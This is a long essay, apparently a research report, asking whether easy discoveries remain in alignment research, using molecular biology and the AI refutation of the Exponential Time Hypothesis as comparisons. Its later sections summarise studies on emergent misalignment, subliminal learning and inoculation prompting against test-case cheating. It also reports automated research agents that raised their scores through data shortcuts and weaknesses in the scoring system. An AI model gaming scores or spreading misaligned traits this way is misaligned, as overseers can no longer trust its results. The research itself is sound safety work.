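| DNA sequencing | 1977 | Chemistry of how cells copy DNA | Reading a gene letter by letter |
| Polymerase chain reaction (PCR) | 1983–85 | DNA-copying enzymes, later one from a hot-spring microbe | Making huge numbers of copies from a trace of DNA |
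| CRISPR gene editing | 2012 | Another bacterial defence against phages | Changing a chosen gene in a living cell |

Recombinant DNA started with a puzzle in research on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. In the early 1950s Luria and others noticed that phages raised in one strain of bacteria often failed to grow in another. Werner Arber worked out in the 1960s that the second strain was cutting up the phages' DNA. In 1970 Hamilton Smith isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA only at one short sequence. Biologists could then cut a gene out of one organism, join it to a small ring of bacterial DNA and let bacteria copy it. CRISPR has a similar history. Japanese researchers noticed strange repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, and 20 years later a food-ingredients company showed that they help bacteria resist phages.

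Two of the four methods therefore came from the kind of organism that Stent thought biologists had almost finished studying. The biologist interviewed for Web of Stories likewise concluded from this period that routine work creates important new problems that nobody can foresee.

A new tool can also make a field's existing questions easier without creating new ones. Suppose a field has 30 open questions. Ten take 1 to 10 months of work, ten take 10 to 100, and ten take 100 to 1,000. Once people have answered the first ten, even the easiest question left takes more than 10 months, and the field seems to have run out of easy questions. If a new method then makes all the work ten times faster, the next ten questions take 1 to 10 months, as the first ten did. PCR has a similar effect. Before PCR, copying a rare piece of DNA could mean weeks of growing it in bacteria. Each cycle of PCR doubles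 the DNA in a tube, so 30 cycles turn one molecule into about a billion in a few hours.

In the idea production function, φ is a single number, as if past discoveries always helped or hindered new ones by the same amount. In molecular biology, past discoveries helped in bursts, when they led to new tools. Someone who estimated φ between the arrival of one tool and the next would have found mostly fishing out. Stent was writing just before one of the largest bursts.

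Not everything stayed easy after these bursts. In the early 1980s, sequencing a single gene could be a large part of a doctoral thesis, but a few years later it was a routine service. The first human genome took an international project 13 years and roughly $3 billion. Cancer research productivity rose and then fell while the tools kept improving. A new method seems to give its early users a few years in which easy projects are also valuable, before those projects become ordinary.

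Each better AI model gives alignment researchers a new tool, but also another system to make safe.

### A recipe for newcomers

In computer science, the best example of easy work for newcomers came from a theorem. In 1971 Stephen Cook studied satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a row of on–off switches satisfies every rule on a list. In the version called 3-SAT, each rule names three switches and a position for each, and holds if at least one switch is in its named position. With n switches there are 2^n settings, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

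Cook proved that any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can be translated into satisfiability, so a fast method for satisfiability would solve every such problem quickly. P versus NP is the question of whether such a method exists. Leonid Levin independently found much the same result in the Soviet Union. *Satisfiability Algorithms for Restricted Circuit Classes*, a survey of later work, says that satisfiability has been central to the theory ever since.

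In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems, including packing a knapsack and colouring a map-like network, are as hard as satisfiability. The method is a translation in the opposite direction, from satisfiability to the other problem. One of the 21 problems is to find a clique, a group of points in a network that are all linked to each other. To translate a 3-SAT problem with m rules:

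1. Draw one point for each switch position named in a rule, which gives 3m points.
2. Link two points if they come from different rules and don't require the same switch to be both on and off.
3. Look for a clique of m points.

With 10 rules, for example, the network has 30 points and the clique needs 10. A clique of that size must contain one point from each rule, and its points never contradict each other, so setting the switches to match them satisfies every rule. Any setting that satisfies every rule also gives such a clique. A fast way to find cliques would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

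A graduate student could apply this method to a new problem with a pencil and one clever translation from a problem already known to be hard. Each success gave the next person another hard problem to translate from, so earlier discoveries made later ones easier. A 1979 textbook by Michael Garey and David Johnson listed more than 300 such problems. The results were also valuable because programmers could stop looking for a method that was exact and always fast, and try approximations instead.

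Researchers never really ran out of problems, and newcomers could still work on them with few resources, but each new proof became less useful. A proof that a scheduling problem is hard seldom changes anyone's plans when experts already expected that result. Small interpretability projects could also become less useful if students keep finding new "directions" inside language models that nobody uses.

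Alignment also has nothing like Cook's theorem. In 1973, a student who proved a problem hard knew exactly how it related to satisfiability and to P versus NP. Nobody has shown that fixing one kind of misbehaviour in a language model would fix the others, so alignment researchers can copy one another's methods but don't know how far a result for one kind applies to the rest.

### 113 families of algorithms

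Other computer scientists looked for faster algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs follow. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) measured their progress on 113 problems. It grouped all the algorithms that solve the same problem into one family. For instance, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* counts 25 algorithms for sorting a list, including merge sort and bubble sort, as one family. To date each improvement, Sherry and Thompson went through 57 textbooks and nearly 1,140 research papers.

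About half of the algorithm families hardly improved, while 14%, or about 16 of them, improved so much that people could use them in completely new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of the families gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better chips.

One of the large gains was in the maximum subarray problem, which means finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum. Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings* reports that for a list of a million numbers, algorithms for this problem improved much faster than hardware did. The simplest method adds up every possible run separately, which takes on the order of n³ steps for a list of n numbers, or 10^18 for a million. By the late 1970s, Michael Shamos at Carnegie Mellon had a method that took about n × log n steps. Several people had already worked on the problem when Shamos described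 it at a seminar, yet within a minute Jay Kadane, a statistician in the audience, had reportedly thought of a method that took only about n steps.

Kadane's method also has little room left to improve, because any method has to read all n numbers. A family can stop improving because it is near a limit like this, because researchers are stuck, or because nobody is trying. The figure of one half combines all three cases, so we can't tell from it how many families had run out of easy discoveries.

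An average across a whole field can be misleading. Algorithm Wiki points out that even four algorithm families differ by orders of magnitude, so a handful of case studies can't represent the whole field. Alignment probably varies as much from topic to topic. Someone deciding what to work on would learn more from the recent record of one topic, such as detecting deception, than from a judgement about alignment in general.

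A new tool can make algorithms easier to find, as new tools did for genes. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that good ideas for algorithms may always be plentiful but hard to explore without enough computing power. If so, algorithms for parallel computers should keep improving quickly, because parallel hardware has. This may be right for algorithms that people improve by running experiments, but it does not explain Kadane's algorithm, whose discovery needed no computer.

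### A hypothesis that almost everyone relied on

Satisfiability looked like a problem with no easy discoveries left. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. Each extra variable would then multiply the work by some fixed amount. The hypothesis allows faster algorithms, as long as their running time still grows exponentially.

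The record on 3-SAT seemed to support this. In 2011 Timon Hertli proved that a method could solve a formula with n switches in about 1.30704^n steps. For 100 switches, that is around 400 billion steps, compared with 10^30 for trying every setting. In August 2026, *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, still listed the best figure as about 1.307032^n. For a formula with 1,000 switches, 15 years of improvements had reduced the number of steps by less than 1%.

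Computer scientists treated such failures as evidence. Students heard in an MIT lecture that they needed to know the existing techniques for satisfiability to understand why people believe the hypothesis. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Vyas and Williams, 2020) describes the same reasoning for an even stronger hypothesis. All three known approaches ran into the same limit, so people had guessed that no approach could do better. The paper then shows that this guess is wrong for randomly generated formulas.

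Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog *Computational Complexity* with Lance Fortnow, was more careful. In notes from about 2024, posted in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), he listed the many people who had failed to solve satisfiability quickly as a reason to think it hard, but added, "This is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting." Such failures are stronger evidence when the attempts differ more. If a faster method existed and 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance that they would all miss it would be less than 1%. If they all relied on the same three approaches, their failures would be closer to three pieces of evidence than to a hundred.

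In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like the strong version of ETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Other researchers had derived many results from these assumptions. For example, if ETH is true, the obvious way to find small cliques in a large network is close to the best possible.

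### The refutation

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. The algorithm solves 3-SAT in about

2^(n · log log n ÷ √(log n))

steps, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The exponent still grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of it. Using logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 0.66n when n is 2^100 and 0.13n when n is 2^10,000. Because this multiple eventually falls below any constant c, ETH is false. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

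Anthropic posted its own refutation a day later. According to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), an internal model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, when Fortnow wrote about the news in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own but that they had used ChatGPT extensively.

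The result has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow pointed out that the algorithm doesn't help with some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Results that depended on ETH lost their support but may still be true. The refutation is valuable mainly because it corrected a belief that much of the field had relied on.

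### Overlooked, or newly easy?

A proof that is easy to read may have been very hard to find, so the short proofs don't show that the answer had been within reach since 1999. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that famous theorems in the field often had difficult first proofs, which other people simplified years later. One example is the PCP theorem. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding its original proof, and Irit Dinur later found a much better one. Impagliazzo called OpenAI's first version "completely unreadable", as Xu Yue (2026) reported in *China Science Daily*, and a group of experts helped to prepare a clearer version before OpenAI released it. People who simplify a proof also have the large advantage of knowing that one exists.

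The low cost of the discovery is more surprising. Anthropic's model produced 14 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. That is about 10 million words, which would take a person some 700 hours to read. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, the output would cost $700. This excludes the cost of training the model and any failed attempts, but it is still very little for a question that had been open for 27 years.

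The timing suggests that the arrival of AI models mattered more than any change in the problem. The people who knew satisfiability best, including the two who proposed the hypothesis, had not found the algorithm since 1999. Then two companies' models found one independently within about ten days of each other. If the result had been easy for people, someone would probably have found it sooner. Anthropic's paper cites work ranging from the theory of algorithms to octonions, an exotic number system with eight dimensions. Few people know both subjects well, but a language model has read about both, so the burden of knowledge that slows human specialists may slow AI less. That could help explain why the models succeeded, but Mazor and Pass later got the result with elementary methods, so the exotic mathematics can't have been essential.

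The other explanation also has some merit. Many researchers had worked on 3-SAT, but most of them were trying to speed up exponential methods or to build on the hypothesis. Anyone who believed it had little reason to spend years trying to refute it. A problem can therefore attract many researchers while one possible answer gets little attention. This may be the most useful lesson for a newcomer, since alignment researchers also share assumptions that few try to disprove.

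OpenAI's earlier results point the same way. On 6 October it had released proofs for 372 open problems, including the unique games conjecture, another assumption on Fortnow's list from 2016. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalled expecting in January that this proof was another 10 to 20 years away. Another of the problems was how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. For nearly 70 years mathematicians had known only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey, a biologist known for work on ageing, ruled out four colours with a network of 1,581 points. Others then made the network smaller but could not rule out five. OpenAI's AI ruled out five by using an older idea, about colourings that have measurable areas, in a way nobody had before. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that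 I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, saw this as a clear case of a search that had reached its limits and needed a new approach.

However, *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems that OpenAI gave it. The best reading is that AI made some hard problems easy and left most of them hard, much as PCR made only some questions in biology easier to answer. It is not clear that human newcomers gained much from this. O'Donnell and Pass, who quickly found simpler proofs, were already established researchers.

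### How far the comparison goes

Both fields are well known because they succeeded, so they are a biased guide to what happens in young fields. According to the *Social Research Glossary*, most of the new research groups that Mullins's model describes are not successful. In the late 1960s, for example, chemists published hundreds of papers on polywater, supposedly a new and thicker form of water. The field was young, with simple equipment and many untouched questions, but it ended when other chemists showed that the samples were contaminated. Failed predictions are also more memorable than correct ones, so historians of science often retell Stent's story, while few people remember the scientists who rightly gave up on a field that never recovered.

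Alignment researchers may also have less time than researchers in these two fields had. Twenty-seven years passed between Delbrück's course and recombinant DNA, and 27 between the proposal of ETH and its refutation. Researchers in either field could wait for a better tool. If alignment researchers have only ten years, it matters much less to them that an apparently exhausted topic might reopen in thirty.

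The most important difference is that molecular biologists and computer scientists could usually tell when they had succeeded. A phage experiment gave a count by the next morning, and other laboratories could repeat it. Lean can often check whether a proof is correct without an expert's help. This is why a success rate below 10% was still useful to OpenAI. It solved 372 problems, so it must have tried more than 3,700, and checking the proofs separated the successes from the failures. Nobody has a test like that for a plan to make a superintelligent system safe, so thousands of AI-generated plans would help much less, even if a tenth of them would work.

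## How have newcomers to alignment research fared?

In 2025, people early in their alignment careers helped discover emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and inoculation prompting, all of which many others then followed up. All three discoveries came from fairly cheap experiments on language models. They are good evidence that the field still had easy discoveries to make in 2025, but the people who made them worked with others, and few were complete beginners.

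### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and seven colleagues reported an experiment in which they trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the reply contained a security flaw but no warning. None of the examples were about ethics or AI. When asked a small set of chosen questions on other subjects, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to these questions.

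The effect varies a lot from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. OpenAI also found a pattern inside its models that becomes more active when the misaligned behaviour appears.

Some people on Twitter called the result obvious. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Emergent Misalignment* that most of them had not expected it. Owain Evans, the senior author, had foreseen that people would call it obvious and had asked researchers beforehand which results would surprise them.

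Five of the eight authors, including Betley and Evans, had published a paper a month earlier on whether models can describe habits they picked up in training, including writing insecure code. The team therefore seems to have found emergent misalignment by looking more closely at a kind of model it already had. Evans had worked on AI safety for about a decade. In a 2026 interview, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him as the director of TruthfulAI, a non-profit that studies the psychology of language models.

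The experiment was cheap to run. OpenAI charged customers $25 per million tokens to fine-tune GPT-4o, which means training it further on their own examples. If each example had about 300 tokens, one training run cost around $45. The team did many runs and also tested other models, but salaries were almost certainly the largest expense.

### Subliminal learning

In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and six colleagues showed that one language model can pass a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

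Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, although the effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. Companies often train new models on the output of older ones, and removing visibly bad text would not stop this kind of transmission.

The idea probably grew out of work on emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, an April 2025 talk, Evans described telling a model to be evil, asking it for random-looking numbers and training another model on them. Those numbers contained hints, such as 666. Cloud and colleagues removed the hints and found that traits still passed from one model to the other.

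Cloud and Le did the work during the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays people to spend several months on safety research with mentors from the company. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Evans were listed last on the paper, where senior researchers usually appear. Cloud had already led the 2024 paper on gradient routing, the technique behind GRAM, and so had at least nine months' experience of alignment research. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, so a single run probably cost no more than a run on insecure code.

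### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting reduces an unwanted behaviour by asking for it during training. A model trained on programming solutions that cheat by working only on the test cases normally learns to cheat. If developers add an instruction to each training example asking for code that works only on the test cases, the model cheats less on ordinary requests later. One explanation is that a model already told to cheat has less to learn from an example of cheating, so the training changes its general behaviour less.

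Two groups published papers on inoculation prompting in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of Spanish and French answers, and the model then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish examples, the trained model reliably answered in French. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from three different datasets.

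The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), used mostly small open models in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment, all the solutions in the training data were cheats. With two of the four instructions the group tried, the model still solved more problems correctly after training than before, probably because it had learned to follow instructions and write valid code. But the method could be fragile. One instruction, which told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, became much less effective when the group changed "Behave" to "Respond".

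Both groups included people in training or early in their careers. In one, Daniel Tan of University College London and Anders Woodruff of McGill University worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, with money from three funders. In the other, the two lead authors were Anthropic Fellows, and five more of the eleven authors were at MATS, the best-known alignment fellowship. The last two authors were Marks and Fabien Roger of Anthropic.

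Betley's paper already contained part of the idea. In one comparison, users asked for the insecure code for educational purposes, and the trained model did not become misaligned. Anyone could have read that in February 2025, but Tan and Niels Warncke, who both worked on inoculation prompting, had co-written the paper.

The two groups had started independently. According to *Inoculation prompting*, the post that announced both papers, they learned about each other too late to merge their projects, so they agreed on a name and published on the same day. The post also mentions a third group, led by Ariana Azarbal, which was applying the idea to reinforcement learning at the same time. Duplication like this lowers λ in the idea production function.

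Some of the extra work was still useful, because one group working alone might have assumed that its result held generally. Tan's group found that an instruction worked poorly when it described only half of the training examples, but Wichers's group got good results with instructions to cheat when half of the training solutions were cheats and half were correct. In the discussion below the post, a member of Wichers's group suggested follow-up experiments to resolve the conflict.

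A later paper, *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, showed that any fixed instruction during training, even an arbitrary one, can stop a habit from appearing when the instruction is absent. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore have little to do with asking for the bad behaviour. The same effect can weaken habits the developer wants to keep, though varying the wording of the instruction helps.

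### One network

The three discoveries are closer to one network's success than to three separate successes. Betley, Evans and Anna Sztyber-Betley worked on the first two. Marks worked on subliminal learning and with Wichers's group, and Marks, Betley and Evans all commented on a draft by Tan's group. Early molecular biology depended in a similar way on the people around Delbrück.

This network gave newcomers problems, methods and early news of odd results. Azarbal's record shows how quickly that could help. In spring 2025, Azarbal was first author of a project at SPAR, a part-time programme that matches newcomers with mentors, with Cloud as a co-author. By October, Azarbal was at MATS, had co-written the Wichers paper and had led the separate study of reinforcement learning. The Wichers paper reused a mathematics exercise from the SPAR project to test whether models learn to flatter users.

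Newcomers to alignment often already had research experience. People who advise applicants say that those accepted by selective full-time fellowships have typically led a paper at a major machine-learning conference or done something comparable. The three cases are therefore most informative about people with technical training who join an experienced group, and much less so about people who start alone.

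### The projects nobody remembers

These three findings are famous because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often newcomers succeed. Nobody seems to have counted the fellowship projects from the same year that found nothing, or whose results nobody used. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 newcomers finished a fellowship in 2025 and ten of them led work as influential as these papers. The success rate would be 1%. If only 100 of the newcomers had the same mentors and resources as the successful ones, the rate for that group could be 10%. The three findings are consistent with either rate.

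A fair count would start with every project in a cohort, define success, and check each project a year or two later. One possible measure of success is follow-up work by other people. More than 40 later posts and comments link to the joint post on inoculation prompting, for example. But an idea can be popular without making AI safer, or turn out to matter despite getting little attention.

### Applicants and places

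The fellowships do publish some figures on applicants. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an analysis of how it chose its summer 2026 cohort, reports about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places with roughly 100 mentors, an acceptance rate of 5.5%. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), the Anthropic Fellows Program accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, which would be a little over 30 people. The same guide gives acceptance rates of 3–10% for other selective full-time programmes and about 20% for part-time remote ones.

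Many people apply to several programmes, so the total number of applicants is smaller than these figures suggest. Someone with an independent 5% chance at each of five programmes would have a 23% chance of getting into at least one. The true chance is lower because the programmes look for similar things, so an applicant rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the others.

Each place is also fairly expensive. MATS offers each fellow in its winter 2027 cohort $1,250 a week for living expenses and $2,000 a week for computing. Over 12 weeks, that is $39,000 per fellow, not counting housing, meals and the mentor's time. Helping a newcomer choose the right training run and interpret it costs far more than the run itself, which may cost $45.

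Those who get in seem to do well afterwards. MATS has reported that about 80% of the fellows who finished before 2025 now work in AI safety. That is high for a field with so few jobs, but it does not show how much the fellowship helped, because people who can beat nineteen out of twenty other applicants might have found work without it. A better test would compare the last people accepted with those who just missed a place, since the two groups should be very similar. The figure also includes everyone with a job in the field, regardless of the quality of their research.

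### Can mentors recognise promise?

If mentors could reliably identify the applicants who will do good work, the low acceptance rates would matter less to the field. When choosing its summer 2026 fellows, MATS tried to measure research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has done the work. Applicants assessed an imaginary research direction involving nanobots. The test was optional for each mentor's group, and 393 people took it.

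Before the test, a language model had already screened out applicants who clearly fell short. Language models also helped to score the rest. For experimental research, the overall score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 0.85 if their experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. An applicant with equal marks in all three parts therefore lost 20% of their total score for coming from a distant field. This builds something like the pivot penalty into admissions. It probably makes sense for an average applicant, but it also filters out some of the people most likely to bring an unfamiliar method.

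MATS then checked whether the taste test predicted which applicants mentors would rank for an offer or a waiting-list place. It did, but only weakly. In a random pair of one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom no mentor did, the ranked applicant had the higher test score about 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The overall score did about as well, at 62%.

| Result on the taste test | Applicants | Share ranked by a mentor |
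|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 12% |

The two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03), so together they should predict better than either alone. If both are roughly bell-shaped, combining them would raise the figure from 63% to about 68%, which would still put the wrong applicant first in nearly a third of such pairs.

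Several features of the data make the result harder to interpret. MATS kept applicants flagged for misusing AI in the analysis. They scored as highly on average as the top group, but mentors seldom ranked them, so the test probably predicts a little better among honest applicants. The weakest candidates had also already been removed based on their overall score, which usually makes a score look less useful among those who remain. But mentors seem to have seen the test results, so part of the agreement may come from mentors following the scores.

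A more serious limitation is that MATS used mentors' rankings as the outcome. A mentor's choice of whom to work with is only a guess about who will do good research. To find out whether the test measures research taste, MATS would have to compare the scores with what fellows later discovered, including some fellows with low scores. Until someone does this, rejection by a fellowship is fairly weak evidence that a person can't do the work.

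### What the fellowships ask people to study

Newcomers do not choose their topics freely either. Pranjal Garg had spent several months applying for work in AI safety, mostly without success, and had read many project descriptions along the way. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg's survey published on 2 December 2026, collects the projects and mentors that four programmes advertise: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg labelled each with its research themes to see what the field is training its next researchers to do.

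Garg describes these projects as bets by senior researchers. The description fits, because a mentor who offers a project expects someone to finish it in about three months and hopes the result will be worth having. The list of projects should therefore contain much of what experienced people consider low-hanging fruit. It will leave out ideas that take longer, that mentors have not thought of, or that no mentor has time to supervise.

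Many mentors can help with a common topic on such a list, so a beginner who chooses it will learn faster, but many other beginners will be working on it in the same months. Groups with similar training and mentors can easily arrive at the same idea, as happened with inoculation prompting.

### Too many directions, too few places

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they "have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them." Yet applicants such as Garg struggle to find any position, and MATS turns away about 2,000 people in a single round. Both accounts can be accurate, because newcomers need a salary and a supervisor as well as a research direction.

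The field is also short of researchers who can work independently. Most research directions start as a vague question, and someone has to turn it into an experiment, notice when the results are misleading and decide when to give up. Newcomers who can do this alone are useful from the first month, but the rest need help from researchers who can, whose time is already scarce.

Suppose each newcomer takes up five hours of an experienced researcher's week. A strong newcomer does work that would have taken the researcher 15 hours, a net gain of ten. A weaker one does work that would have taken three, a net loss of two. If one applicant in six is strong and nobody can tell which, taking on a random applicant gains nothing on average, because one gain of ten hours cancels five losses of two. A team could therefore have hundreds of good research directions and still be right not to hire. If a selection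 test raised the share of strong newcomers to one in three, each newcomer would bring an average gain of two hours a week. Better selection would then make more places worthwhile, as well as filling the existing ones with better people.

If one in ten of the 2,200 applicants to MATS could do good research with a mentor, there would be 220 capable people for 120 places, so even perfect selection would leave many of them out. It is hard to add mentors quickly. The 100 mentors at MATS equal about a sixth of McAleese's 2025 count of technical safety researchers, although some of the mentors work on policy. Most also have their own research jobs, which may be why they take on little more than one fellow each on average.

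Computing power is less of an obstacle for projects like these. The experiments behind all three findings used small open models or a commercial fine-tuning service, and the $2,000 a week that MATS provides would pay for more than 40 runs like the one on insecure code. It would cover little of the cost of training a large model from scratch. Some experiments need a company's unreleased models or training data, so a newcomer can run them only with a job at the company or a collaborator there.

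Newcomers don't have access to every good idea. Anthropic's surplus ideas are directions that its own researchers find exciting, and an outsider may never hear of most of them. The three findings suggest that useful ideas often come from odd details in recent experiments, which people close to the work see first. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) sums up much of the advice from a conference in Oxford as "Do things. Ideally with other people." The main reason given was that other people help a beginner correct mistaken views faster. Working with others may also be the easiest way to hear about such details early.

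Katalina Hernandez helped run a five-day course on AI safety for 19 senior lawyers and risk managers. *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) argues that more people than ever want to do safety research, and that the main obstacles to progress are now a lack of political will and market incentives. This would be a strong reason to do something other than research if working safety methods were going unused, but it is a weaker reason in areas where nobody has a method that works. Hernandez works on the use of AI by ordinary companies, where existing knowledge can already improve contracts and the choice of suppliers.

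Anthropic's response to its shortage should worry beginners more. Wen and colleagues mention the shortage as a reason to build AI agents that do alignment research, not as a reason to hire more people. They want to give the agents well-specified problems so that human researchers have time for vaguer and riskier ones. But a mentor would normally give well-specified problems to a beginner, because they need the least supervision.

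The number of jobs may grow anyway. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, by someone who mapped the field's organisations for MATS in spring 2026, describes that period as just before a large increase in funding. New money can create jobs within months, but new researchers need years to become good mentors. If the funding arrives as expected, people who enter the field in 2027 may find it easier to get paid but harder to get attention from experienced researchers.

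## What do automated researchers reveal about which alignment problems are easy?

In two experiments in 2026, Anthropic gave alignment problems to automated alignment researchers (AARs), which are AI agents that propose, run and analyse experiments by themselves. Nobody has counted the fellowship projects that found nothing, but the AARs' logs record every failure. They therefore show how much improvement was still available on each problem and how many attempts it took to find.

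Both experiments used outcome-gradable problems, meaning software can score progress on them without an expert's judgement. Most alignment problems cannot be scored this way. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the first experiment, describes the problem the company chose as "unusually well-suited to automation".

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Wen and colleagues ran the first experiment, on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model label the training examples for a stronger one. Here the weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the stronger one had 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

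The teacher makes mistakes, and a student that copies it exactly will learn them. But the student may already know enough to do better than its teacher. The score for this is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 65%, the PGR is 0.25.

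Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including computing. Researchers had been publishing methods for this problem since 2023, so large gains remained after a few years of work.

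The agents achieved far more than the authors for about the same money, but they could invent new methods, whereas the authors only tuned old ones. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its second experiment, two authors working seven eight-hour days would cost $16,800. *Takes on Automating Alignment*, a forum post from April 2026, objects that people might have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, but 800 hours of work would take one person 20 weeks full-time and cost $120,000 at the same rate.

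It is less clear how useful the new methods are elsewhere. The best one also worked on two other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 for checking mathematical answers and 0.47 for checking computer code. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had achieved a PGR of 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. This was a single trial of one method, and they suspect they set it up badly. But they also found that agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they work with.

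The agents sometimes raised their scores without solving the problem, by using shortcuts in the data or weaknesses in the scoring system. Wen and colleagues disqualified the entries they caught but had not predicted any of these tricks.

### Nine agents with the same idea

In the main run, each agent started with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without suggestions, and these soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Their final PGR was almost three times the human score, or a little below 0.69.

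To track this, Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families and calculated the entropy of the mix at each point in the run:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents work on nine different families, H is about 3.2 bits. If six work on one family and three on another, H is about 0.9 bits, and if all nine work on the same family, it is zero. The entropy fell quickly among the agents without suggestions and stayed higher among those with them.

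This is an unusually direct measurement of duplication. Both teams had the same number of agents and used the same model, so the difference in their scores probably comes from how they divided the work. Some of it could be luck, since there was only one team of each kind. In the idea production function, λ is a fixed property of a field, but here a sentence of advice to each agent seems to have raised it. Human newcomers who choose from the same lists of projects might benefit from similar advice.

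### Ten known faults

In the second experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten common faults in language models. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, was previously titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to faults that researchers already know how to measure.

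Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, training a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one graphics card to train the model and shared the result with the other four.

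Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Chen and colleagues combined the shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 50%, 50% and 4% have an ordinary average of 35% but a geometric mean of 22%. A method scores zero overall if there is even one benchmark it doesn't improve.

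| Fault | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
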